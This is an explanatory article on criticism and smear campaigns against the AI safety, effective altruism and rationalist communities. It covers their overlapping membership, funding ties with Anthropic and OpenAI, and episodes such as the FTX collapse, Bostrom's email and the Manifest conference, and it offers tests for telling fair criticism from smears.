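# Smear campaigns and reputational attacks on the AI safety community

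## Who is being attacked, and when is criticism a smear?

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders and advocates who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many of them worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Many came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and careers, or through the rationalist community, a network that grew out of blogs about clear thinking.

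Since about 2020, journalists, academics, investors, AI companies and politicians have publicly criticised these people, sometimes for what they argue and sometimes for who they are. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that by September 2026 the US Defense Department was posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Some of the criticism is accurate and some is false, but much of it draws an unsupported inference from a fact. The criticism also often treats the three groups as one.

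### Three groups that overlap

Effective altruism goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The movement's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, lists four principles: some ways of helping do far more good than others, so scale should guide choices; people far away, people not yet born and animals count too; beliefs should change with the evidence; and spending money on one cause leaves less for others.

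In practice this means looking for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. That search led to malaria nets and to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems keep furthering human values even once they match or surpass people. *Effective altruism in depth* argues that AI as capable as people is more likely than not this century, that humans could lose control of it or a tiny elite could use it to seize power, and that only a few thousand researchers work on the problem. It lists AI as one of five example causes, alongside pandemics, health in poor countries, factory farming and better decision-making.

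Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. It strengthens the case for AI safety work because a catastrophe would also harm every later generation. But effective altruists need not be longtermists, and *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes its sample of effective altruists as lukewarm on the idea.

The rationalist community grew out of posts about rationality that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, began writing in 2006 on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. In February 2009 those posts became the basis for a separate site, LessWrong, whose stated aim is to help people hold true beliefs and reach their goals. Members are fond of Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and apply the same habits of reasoning to AI, nutrition, history and relationships.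 According to LessWrong's welcome page, the community has a strong interest in AI because the study of AI overlaps with the study of reasoning, Yudkowsky's writing set the tone, and many members who wanted to improve the world became convinced early on that AI would matter enormously.

Yudkowsky also co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which now regards human extinction as the default result of further AI development. In 2025 he and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most outsiders have this position in mind when they use the word "doomer", a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity.

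The AI safety field is wider than either circle. Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, helped to found a research centre for it at the University of California, Berkeley, and the big AI companies have their own alignment teams. The underlying worry is not confined to a subculture either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The sample included AI safety researchers, which probably raises the figure, and thinking that researchers should be concerned is a much weaker position than expecting a catastrophe.

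*Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) describes people in the field working on computer chips, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and export controls. Abi Olvera, who has followed effective altruism since before its 2017 conference, calls those who put the chance of extinction above 50% a loud minority, though this is based on the people Olvera knows and not on a count. Olvera also notes that MacAskill found the Yudkowsky and Soares book disappointing. That disagreement is public, and it is between a founder of effective altruism and the best-known rationalist, on the question that outsiders assume unites them.

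### Why one membership does not imply another

Of the 265 LessWrong users who said in 2024 whether they belonged to the effective altruism community, 26% said yes, 31% chose "sorta" and 43% said no. Nearly half said they did not belong to the AI alignment community. These were volunteers on one website, so the percentages are only indicative, but they are evidence against the idea that LessWrong, effective altruism and AI alignment are a single organisation.

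The groups also seem to be drifting apart. As AI safety grew, it built its own training programmes, and Olvera reports that many people now join because they care about AI and not because of effective altruism. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a growing number of former effective altruists who have dropped that label and say only that they work on AI safety. The two trends look alike from outside, but the difference matters for the attacks, because someone who dropped the label last year still has the same former colleagues, and perhaps the same funder, while someone who arrived through a computer science degree has no tie to effective altruism to hide.

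Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has known many rationalists for nearly twenty years, thinks the argument about membership misses the point. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, groups philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry into one "EA formation", and cares about whether a shared set of ideas and methods has shaped how a person acts, not whether they are formally a member. Rao has a point, because the movement defines itself very loosely. *Effective altruism in depth* counts anyone who applies the principles as a participant, and a group defined this way can claim its successes and disown its embarrassments. Rao's grouping is useful for asking where an idea came from or how influence spreads, but much less useful for assigning blame, because a shared way of thinking does not make one person answerable for what another did.

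Six organisations recur in the disputes:

- Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences, supports hundreds of local groups and moderates the movement's online forum.
- LessWrong is the rationalists' main forum.
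- METR is a nonprofit that measures what the most advanced AI models can do.
- OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reportedly received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, according to Scribner.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Scribner cites *Time* magazine's finding of deep EA ties among its early staff and funders, though neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

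### Criticism, reputational attack and smear

Criticism, however harsh, gives reasons for thinking that a claim, policy or action is wrong. Rao's essay, for example, argues that the EA formation is good at stating uncertainty inside a model, by saying 60% where someone else would say 80%, but bad at doubting the model itself, including its assumptions about what has value and which futures matter. An effective altruist may find that unfair, but can answer the argument.

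A reputational attack aims to lower the standing of a person or group. It can be justified, as when a newspaper exposes a fraud. A smear is a reputational attack on the target's character that is false, misleading or irrelevant to their arguments, and is meant to discredit them. Intent is the hardest part to establish because people often repeat falsehoods in good faith. A false statement counts as an error unless there is evidence that the speaker knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true.

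Four questions help to sort the cases.

1. Is the factual claim true? Most attacks contain something checkable, such as a grant, a job or a quotation, with a good deal of colouring around it. A true fact can still mislead. "Took money from a billionaire" means one thing if the gift was most of a budget and another if it was 2%.
2. Does the claim bear on the argument, or only on the person?
3. Does the speaker disclose their own interests? An investor in AI companies gains if regulation fails. A safety nonprofit raises money more easily when people are frightened. Readers need to know about both.
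4. Is there evidence of coordination? Similar phrases in the same week prove little, since people copy each other. Contracts, payments, shared scripts and testimony from participants are better evidence. The same standard applies to a charge of astroturfing, which means presenting an organised and funded campaign as spontaneous public feeling.

Whether a criticism is a smear depends mostly on whether it is true and relevant. Readers can use disclosure and coordination to judge how carefully to check it and who is responsible for it. A paid, secretive campaign can spread a true and important fact, and a sincere blogger with no backers can smear someone.

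### When motives count as evidence

An ad hominem argument uses something bad about a speaker, or about the speaker's situation, against the speaker's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* distinguishes three versions. In the abusive version, people reject a view because its holder has an unattractive trait, as when they reject Thompson's plan for the wetlands because Thompson was arrested for hunting without a licence. In the circumstantial version, they reject a view because it serves the holder's interests, as when they dismiss a factory owner's pollution study without reading it, even though the study may be both self-serving and sound. In the third version, *tu quoque* ("you too"), they reject advice because the adviser doesn't follow it. People use this version against researchers who warn about AI while working for a company that builds it.

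Guilt by association discredits a claim by pointing to its author's tie to someone disliked. Such a tie sometimes matters, but a critic has to show both that it exists and that the fault carries over to the matter in dispute. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was effective altruism's leading representative before he was convicted of fraud. His case is fair evidence about how well the movement judged its donors, but not about whether people can control a very capable AI system.

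Some appeals to character are legitimate, and Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* covers these along with the fallacious ones. The most important distinction here is between testimony and argument. Suppose a researcher says that an unreleased model behaved dangerously in a private test. Outsiders can't rerun the test, so they have to decide how far to trust the researcher, whose salary, funding, friendships and past accuracy are all relevant. The same is true of someone who forecasts a 20% chance of catastrophe without showing how they reached that number. But if the researcher publishes the model, the method and the data, anyone competent can check them for mistakes, and critics who point to the funder instead are avoiding that work.

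Real cases often fall between these two. A journalist or senator may be unable to judge a technical report, and so has to treat its argument much like testimony. The source of funding is then a reasonable ground for seeking a second opinion, though not for concluding that the report is wrong. Funding can also bias a whole field without corrupting a single paper. If one donor pays for most of the research on a topic, each study may be honest while the choice of questions reflects the donor's priorities. This objection applies to the body of work and can't be used to refute an individual result.

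Character is also relevant when a person asks for power. Someone who wants to run a regulator, or to control a dangerous technology on everyone else's behalf, is asking people to rely on their judgement and honesty.

### The test on an invented case

A hypothetical nonprofit, the Harbor Institute, publishes a study in which an AI model helped untrained volunteers plan a cyberattack. It calls for compulsory testing before release. A columnist responds, "Harbor is a billionaire's mouthpiece, and its director used to live with a convicted fraudster."

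The columnist's facts are accurate. Harbor's accounts show that one wealthy donor supplies 70% of its budget, and the director did share a flat with the fraudster ten years earlier. But "mouthpiece" also implies that the donor dictates the findings, and the columnist offers nothing to support that.

The study's methods and data are public, so the donor has no bearing on whether the result is right. But the director has also told a legislature that Harbor's unpublished tests were far worse. Lawmakers have to take that claim on trust, so they should know about the 70%, but the flatmate is irrelevant to both the study and the testimony.

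The columnist did not mention advising an AI company that opposes compulsory testing. This is a serious omission, but it doesn't affect whether the 70% figure is true. Two other writers used the word "mouthpiece" in the same week, which might be a campaign or imitation. An email from the company supplying the word would show that it was a campaign.

The column therefore makes a fair point about funding, an unsupported accusation, and a remark about a flatmate that is a smear if it was meant to discredit the study, so no single label describes the whole column.

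### The charges that recur

The accusations don't all fit together. It is difficult, for instance, to be both a marketing arm of the AI industry and a plot to cripple it, although different members of a loose community could in principle be guilty of each. Seven charges come up repeatedly:

- Cult: the groups cut members off from ordinary life and bind them to leaders who preach an apocalypse.
- Billionaire front: a few rich donors pay for what looks like independent research or public concern. *The past and future of AI safety*, an article hostile to a Californian AI bill, calls Open Philanthropy "EA's money arm".
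- Industry hype: warnings about extinction advertise how powerful the product is, and help large companies to win rules that small rivals can't afford.
- Distraction from present harms: talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from people whom AI already hurts.
- Left-wing plot: AI safety is progressive politics under another name. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, which establishes the leaning but not the plot.
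- Foreign interest: slowing American AI serves China, or foreign money pays for the campaign to slow it.
- Incitement to violence: people who hear that AI will kill everyone may decide to attack those who build it.

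## How has the community's social structure shaped its reputation?

Several of the charges against the AI safety community, especially "cult" and "billionaire front", start from the fact that its members often know each other very well. They read the same websites and apply to the same few funders, some share houses or marry each other, and many have worked for the companies whose products worry them. These ties have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but they mean that an outsider can't treat one member's praise of another as independent, and that what embarrasses one member quickly embarrasses the rest.

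### Houses, offices and a private vocabulary

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces how the field and its donors developed together. The chapter is a history and literature review with no original interviews or survey data. Campos also founded SaferAI, a nonprofit in the field. In their account, the field began among transhumanists, who think people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans, and turned to the dangers only in 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom talked with its members on mailing lists for more than a decade before publishing *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that made the subject much better known.

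The people who wanted to build such AI and the people who feared it knew each other from the start. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to Peter Thiel, then the institute's main donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

Many of these people settled around San Francisco Bay. Berkeley in particular has group houses where rationalists and effective altruists live together. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, also kept a shared office there for people working on AI risk until it closed the office in 2023. According to Campos and Schiff, Lightcone seriously doubted whether the office did more good than harm, since it offered opportunities to help speed up AI.

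Someone whose housemates, friends and employer all belong to one small field will find it hard to criticise that field and harder to leave it. This is the reasonable part of the charge that the community is a cult, though shared living has ordinary explanations, such as Bay Area rents. Émile Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls effective altruism a dangerous cult. Torres came to oppose the movement in about 2019, within months of disagreeing with a colleague who called it the devil.

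The movement's lack of a leader fits the charge badly. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes that effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thinks this is good, even if it sometimes means that nobody tells the movement's side of the story. Olvera complains that much of the movement has kept quiet while officials and the press single it out, which leaves the loudest members to define it. A leaderless movement can still contain a house or a small group that controls its members, so the charge needs testing group by group. Without a leader, nobody has the authority to expel such a group or to apologise for it.

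The vocabulary also makes the community seem closed. Members worry about "capabilities externalities", the risk that safety work also makes AI more powerful, and about "corrigibility", an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Many head their blog posts with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident the writer is. Rao recalls that Sarah Perry, a former co-blogger, parodied the habit with the status "clown on fire, jumping out of an airplane".

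Every technical field has jargon, and outsiders have found some of this community's useful enough to adopt. "Alignment," for example, began in this circle and is now ordinary language at AI companies. But unlike cardiologists, rationalists also use their jargon outside work, so a stranger at a party may reasonably take it for a sign of membership.

### What the surveys show about who belongs

Outsiders often picture a movement that recruits clever undergraduates who are too inexperienced to question it. Effective altruism does have many university groups, and AI safety needed its own training programmes because for years no university taught the subject. Campos and Schiff list online courses, which some students take without the usual prerequisites, and SERI MATS, a six-month programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

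The survey figures only partly match this picture. In September 2026, Nolan and Forlini were still relying on the 2024 survey of effective altruists, whose respondents were 70% left-leaning, 68.8% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32.4. Half had first got involved at 24 or older, when most people are past undergraduate age, and fewer than one in ten were undergraduates when surveyed. But about 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Nolan and Forlini think this profile makes the movement easy to caricature as elitist and out of touch.

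The 2,078 respondents were volunteers, and nobody knows the true make-up of the movement, so the percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Trends are even less reliable. *EA Survey 2022* had 3,567 respondents, of whom 76.6% leaned left and 2.9% leaned right. By 2024 the left-leaning share had fallen by more than six points and the right-leaning share had risen to 4.5%, but the sample had also shrunk by about 40%. The shift may reflect changed views or a different mix of respondents.

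Critics on the left and right can both use the community's demographics against it. Conservatives can point to the 70% who lean left, and progressives can point to the white men from famous universities. Neither fact is evidence against a technical result. They matter more for the choice of problems, because people with similar backgrounds may overlook what others would notice. Campos and Schiff report that other scholars have complained that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

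The survey also covers effective altruists, not AI safety researchers. Anyone who quotes it to describe AI safety researchers is assuming that the two groups are the same.

### The ties with Anthropic

The best-documented connections are between OpenAI, Anthropic and the community's main funder, Open Philanthropy. Campos and Schiff name three people who reshaped the field from 2015 onwards: the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and began its AI risk programme in 2016. Amodei and Christiano both attended OpenAI's founding dinner, and each led its safety team for a time. When Open Philanthropy announced its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei and Christiano, who both advised the foundation, and was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

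In 2021, Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though some former employees also mention personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many were also effective altruists. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety groups, led the company's first investment round, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested in it. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round.

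Christiano meanwhile set up a research nonprofit, which later incubated METR. Karnofsky is now married to Daniela Amodei and works at Anthropic.

People still move from the community's funders to AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes almost seven years at the funder, much of it spent investigating how soon very powerful AI might arrive and how badly it might go. Carlsmith's new job was to help design Claude's character. Carlsmith showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, and disclosed this in the post.

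eNCA describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in effective altruism's early days who now distances himself from it. Critics tend to treat this as evasion. It may be, but people do leave movements, and they can keep the ideas, friends and employees they found there. Daniela Amodei's marriage settles little either, since a spouse's convictions are poor evidence of one's own. The engagement and later marriage mattered for a narrower reason: while Karnofsky had a say over Open Philanthropy's grants, those decisions could affect close family.

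Torres goes further and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization", on the grounds that Dario Amodei was among the first effective altruists. This is a fairly accurate description of the company's origins, but a much less accurate one of a listed company with more than 5,000 employees, because the founders' beliefs are weak evidence of what later employees believe.

Alex Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 enriched a group of staff who are open effective altruists, are "hiding in plain sight" or are at least curious about the movement. The claim that some are hiding is almost impossible to test, because an employee who truthfully denies being an effective altruist looks exactly like one who is hiding it.

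### How close ties help, and what they cost

The community's social ties brought benefits first. In the 2000s, donors who wanted to fund work on AI risk had no degrees, journals or track records by which to judge applicants. But they could ask people who had argued with an applicant online for years or worked beside them. This gave donors real information, often the only kind available. It also let them decide quickly, which matters in a field where a new model can make a research plan obsolete within months.

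Personal ties also gave the community access to AI companies. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of nearly all the leading AI companies signed it. Campos and Schiff think those signatures explain much of the news coverage, and they attribute this kind of coalition to the field's long-standing contacts with the industry. Campaigners without such contacts would have struggled to get the signatures.

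Conflicts of interest arise because the person best placed to judge an applicant is often a friend, former colleague or housemate. Recusing that person removes the bias but also most of the relevant knowledge. There may be no one to replace them, because some promising research areas have no more than a few dozen people.

The problem is more serious between funders and companies. Campos and Schiff warn that friendship with industry leaders may make the field's core organisations less willing to fund work those leaders would find hostile. They call the potential for conflicts of interest "real", which is fair, but they don't document a case of a funder rejecting a project for this reason. Such a case would be hard to find even if it existed, because people who expect a refusal don't apply.

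The field also gets less outside review, because much of its work appears on its own forums without formal peer review. Commenters there can be harsh about a faulty step in an argument, but they are less likely to question an assumption they all share. Critics have also pointed out that only a minority of the people at the two founding institutes, Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, had a background in technical AI research, so some of their early concepts might not apply to the systems that companies build.

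Bad assumptions are harder to expose in AI safety than in most fields, because the main outcome of interest is a catastrophe that has not happened, and nobody can easily tell which grants made it less likely. Effective altruists have argued for years about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Critics inside the movement say it helped the company succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders, including Moskovitz, answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its approach to safety. No one can observe what would have happened without the grant. When evidence can't settle a question like this, people rely on the judgement of those they trust, who in a small community are often their friends.

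A field that depends on a handful of rich donors is also exposed to the disgrace of any one of them, in a way that a charity with 100,000 small donors is not. Campos and Schiff give Bankman-Fried as the obvious example. Leading effective altruists had vouched for him as well as taking his money, and Torres's case against effective altruism accordingly begins with a lunch he had with William MacAskill in 2012. One lunch is not evidence against the thousands of people who weren't there, but the movement had treated personal endorsements as a reason for trust, so it was poorly placed to object when critics held one against it.

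### Is the movement too close to the companies?

Hostile politicians say that effective altruists want to cripple the AI industry, while people who share the movement's fear of AI increasingly say that it is too close to the industry. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that humanists should lead the opposition instead, because effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has written in the same magazine, *AI Frontiers*, that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs.

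Some effective altruists have described how a conflict of interest could arise without anyone behaving badly. In their account, the movement encourages people to work on AI safety, and some take jobs at an AI company and become rich as its value rises. They give much of the money away, partly to AI safety groups, some of which test or criticise the company. The donors prefer to fund work they find sensible, so groups that want to halt AI development grow more slowly than groups that help companies develop it carefully, and applicants notice which proposals get funded.

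The effective altruists who make this argument also propose testing it by tracking, over several years, whether groups that call for binding limits on AI companies raise money more slowly than the rest of the field. That seems better than guessing at donors' motives.

Much recent behaviour counts against the idea that the companies have already captured the field. AI safety people were among Anthropic's closest allies for most of its existence, but Nolan describes an open break in the months before the flotation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety.

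The day before, the Center for AI Safety had led a public statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the centre's own newsletter, reports over 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wants to start "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can also succeed commercially.

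These protests show that people in the field can attack the company with the closest ties to it. They show less about the influence of money, since a researcher gives up far less by signing a statement than by turning down a grant or a salary. They also came only after the alliance had helped Anthropic recruit for years.

Part of the disagreement is about strategy and would exist even if nobody had friends in the industry. One camp believes that companies will build very powerful AI in any case, so it is better to have worried people inside. It also believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have at least taken the danger more seriously than rivals such as Meta. This camp sees a career move like Carlsmith's as a success. The other camp thinks those two companies have done more than anyone to speed up the race, and that their safety research doesn't make up for it.

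The natural defence of this arrangement is that in any young specialist field, the few people who understand the problem inevitably train, hire and review one another. Campos and Schiff compare AI safety with the early open-source software and nuclear safety communities, which small groups of experts also led. The geneticist Nadav Brandes, who was at first sceptical about effective altruism's turn to AI, told Agence France-Presse that without these pioneers nobody would take the issue seriously today.

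This explains convincingly how the ties arose, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave them alone. The field is now more than twenty years old, and the company at the centre of its social world raised over $81 billion in a single flotation. Other small fields manage conflicts of interest through declarations, recusal and referees from neighbouring disciplines. Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure was a similar step.

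The comparison also leaves out the feature outsiders find strangest, the close friendships between AI safety advocates and people at AI companies. Campos and Schiff compare these to environmental activists being close friends with oil executives, an image they borrow from the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander. Many of the founders shared the companies' belief that very capable AI could be wonderful if somebody built it safely, and the friendships go back to that belief, not to youth or small numbers. People who want AI development to stop have good reason to ask whether their allies still hold it.

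## Which scandals and press investigations do the attacks draw on?

People who call the AI safety community corrupt, cultish or dangerous can cite real events, and they mostly cite the same few. In some, a member committed a crime or mistreated people. In others, an institution ignored a warning or mishandled a complaint, and in others nobody did anything worse than associate with embarrassing people. Critics tend to treat all these events as a single pattern, while defenders tend to respond only to the weakest example.

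### The New York Times and Slate Star Codex, 2020 to 2021

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote Slate Star Codex under his first and middle names. For years it was the best-known rationalist blog after LessWrong. In June 2020 he took it down because Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, was preparing an article about it and had told him the paper would print his full name. Alexander said that patients would find the blog and that strangers had already sent him death threats. Thousands of readers, including well-known academics, signed a petition asking the paper to leave out his full name.

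The paper's defenders answered that journalists normally use real names and that anyone determined could already find Alexander's. Alexander admitted the second point, but said that a name a persistent reader could dig up was different from one that appeared at the top of every search. He left his job, and in January 2021 he published his name himself and started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten. The *Times* article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", came out three weeks later.

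Much of the article was accurate, including its description of a blog read by influential people in technology, a community preoccupied with AI, and a comment section open to people with far-right views. The most disputed passage said that Alexander had "aligned himself with" Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that linked race and IQ. In the post in question, Alexander had agreed with Murray about poverty and a basic income, but a reader of the article would almost certainly have thought he agreed with Murray about race.

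Critics who object to Alexander's views could make a better case by quoting what he has written openly than by linking him to Murray. In 2013 he published a long, sympathetic summary of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement, though he followed it with a longer rebuttal. In 2025 he argued that some notoriously low estimates of average IQ in poor countries were probably about right, and that poverty and ill health could explain them.

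The affair involved no misconduct by a member or an institution. But many rationalists concluded from it that national newspapers would treat them unfairly, and they read later, better-founded reports with that expectation.

### The collapse of FTX, 2022 to 2024

Sam Bankman-Fried went into finance to give his earnings away, a plan effective altruists call "earning to give". In 2017 he founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, with several other effective altruists, and in 2019 he founded FTX. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX could not pay them because it had secretly passed billions of dollars of their deposits to Alameda. FTX filed for bankruptcy within days, and many AI safety groups lost money they had been counting on. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison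 in March 2024.

Bankman-Fried committed the crime with a few colleagues, three of whom pleaded guilty and testified against him. What the movement's leaders should have known is a separate question. In March 2023 *Time* magazine reported that former Alameda staff had warned several of them, including William MacAskill, from 2018 onwards. About half of the firm's employees left in spring 2018 after a failed attempt to remove Bankman-Fried. They complained that he lied, kept poor financial records and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

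MacAskill nevertheless went on to advise FTX's charitable fund. In March 2022 he offered to put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk, who was thinking of buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied "Very much so!" The messages became public through a lawsuit about the Twitter purchase.

*Time*'s report does well on the four questions for telling criticism from smear. Several people who had been there gave similar accounts of the split at Alameda, and nobody has shown the main account to be false. The warnings also bear directly on the disputed charge that the movement's leaders judged a donor badly. The sources had an obvious interest because they had lost a power struggle with Bankman-Fried, but the article disclosed this. Former colleagues who talk to one reporter about a shared experience are not running a coordinated campaign. The article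 also qualified its case by reporting that none of the early employees had foreseen a fraud on this scale, and that one said there had been no "smoking gun".

People retelling the story often drop that limit, turning "they were warned about his character" into "they knew he was stealing", for which there is no evidence. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and the firm found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. The charity did not publish the full report, and the finding does not settle whether people there had misjudged him. Britain's charity regulator also held an inquiry and concluded that the trustees had acted properly to protect the charity after FTX failed, but that conclusion does not cover how anyone responded to the warnings in 2018.

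MacAskill and the rest of the fund's team resigned as FTX was collapsing. MacAskill condemned any deception and pointed to earlier effective altruist writing against the idea that good ends excuse it. Critics reply that Bankman-Fried understood the movement's ideas and took them seriously. Their best evidence is the trial testimony of Alameda's former chief executive, who said Bankman-Fried rejected rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" and thought only the total benefit mattered. This is good evidence of how he excused himself but weaker evidence about effective altruism, since most of its members read the same works and stole from no one. Still, a movement that encourages people to compare harms and benefits on a vast scale has a particular reason to insist on ordinary honesty, and as far as the public record shows, its leaders did not do so when they had the chance in 2018.

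### Nick Bostrom's email, 2023

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom, who ran Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published an apology for an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was in his early twenties. He had heard that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material and decided to publish first. In the email he defended saying provocative things bluntly. His example was the claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people, which he said he believed. He also wrote out a racial slur to show how such a remark would sound to others.

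Nobody disputes that the email is genuine, but people argued about Bostrom's apology. In it, he called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views then or now, but he deferred to people with more relevant knowledge on whether genes play any part in group differences in test scores. Critics, including Émile Torres, took the deferral as a refusal to withdraw the original claim. Others thought he was being honest about a subject he hadn't studied.

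The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words within days, and some effective altruists then accused the centre of abandoning him to protect its image. Bostrom later reported that an Oxford investigation had accepted his apology as sincere and did not consider him a racist. The university closed his institute in April 2024, and critics have sometimes linked the closure to the email. The institute said that the philosophy faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020, more than two years before the email surfaced.

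Nick Bostrom alone wrote the email, and he wrote it many years ago. It is a fair reason to look closely at what he has written about race or human enhancement. But *Superintelligence* argues that a very capable machine with the wrong goals would be hard to stop, and readers can check that argument without trusting him.

### Reports of sexual misconduct, 2023

Three weeks after Bostrom's apology, *Time* published a report on sexual harassment and abuse in effective altruism. Its reporter had spoken to more than 30 people. Seven women described experiences that ranged from unwanted advances by powerful men to coercion and assault. Several blamed the men but also the movement's mostly male membership, its overlap of work and social life, and the way some men treated a woman's reluctance about polyamory (openly having several partners) as a failure of reasoning. Some women also said people in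 the movement had played down their complaints.

A month later, *Bloomberg Businessweek* published similar accounts from women in the Bay Area's rationalist and AI circles. It also described people there who had suffered psychotic episodes and thought constant talk of an AI apocalypse had contributed.

Outsiders can't check most of the individual accounts, because many of the women and nearly all of the accused were anonymous. They can check one, because a trustee of Effective Ventures said publicly that he was the man in one of *Time*'s stories, apologised and resigned. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism had known about the complaint since 2021, and the person responsible for handling it later acknowledged mistakes. The case therefore involved misconduct by an institution as well as by one of its members, because he had kept a senior role while people whose job was to deal with such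 complaints knew about this one.

Some effective altruists objected that neither magazine compared the movement with other communities. They were right that the reports can't establish whether harassment is more common there than in, say, academic philosophy or technology start-ups. But a woman deciding whether to move into a group house with her prospective employer doesn't need that comparison. Shared homes, shared funders and romances between senior and junior people give a man in good standing unusual power over someone who turns him down, and those conditions are well documented, whatever the rate of abuse.

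The community's own attempt at an investigation went badly in a different way. In September 2023, staff at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, published an exposé of how Nonlinear, a small effective altruist organisation, had treated two former employees. The main investigator had spent six months looking specifically for negative information, and put the allegations to Nonlinear's founders less than a week before publication. Lightcone refused the founders' request for one more week to produce evidence against some of the claims. In December, Nonlinear published messages and a contract that contradicted several details. Many of the readers who had praised the exposé belonged to a community that had complained for two years about how the *New York Times* treated Scott Alexander.

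### The Manifest conference, 2024

The prediction-market company Manifold held its forecasting conference, Manifest, in June 2024 at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue owned by Lightcone. The *Guardian* reported that the speakers included several people with a history of promoting eugenics or racist ideas. One was Richard Hanania, a political writer who had admitted to writing for white supremacist sites under a pseudonym when he was younger. He says he has since rejected those views. The paper's headline said that Sam Bankman-Fried had "funded a group with racist ties". The group was Lightcone, from which FTX's administrators were trying to recover nearly $5 million.

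The guest list was public and the lawsuit was real, but the connection the headline drew between them was indirect. Bankman-Fried's companies gave money to Lightcone in 2022, Lightcone rented its venue to Manifold in 2024, and Manifold invited speakers, some of whom had written offensive things. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have thought that Bankman-Fried had funded racism.

The organisers said they had invited people because they were interested in forecasting and worth arguing with, and that they had not endorsed their opinions. On the Effective Altruism Forum, some attendees wrote that there were too many such speakers for it to be a coincidence, and that conversations about race and eugenics had made them uncomfortable. Others defended the invitations as a matter of free inquiry.

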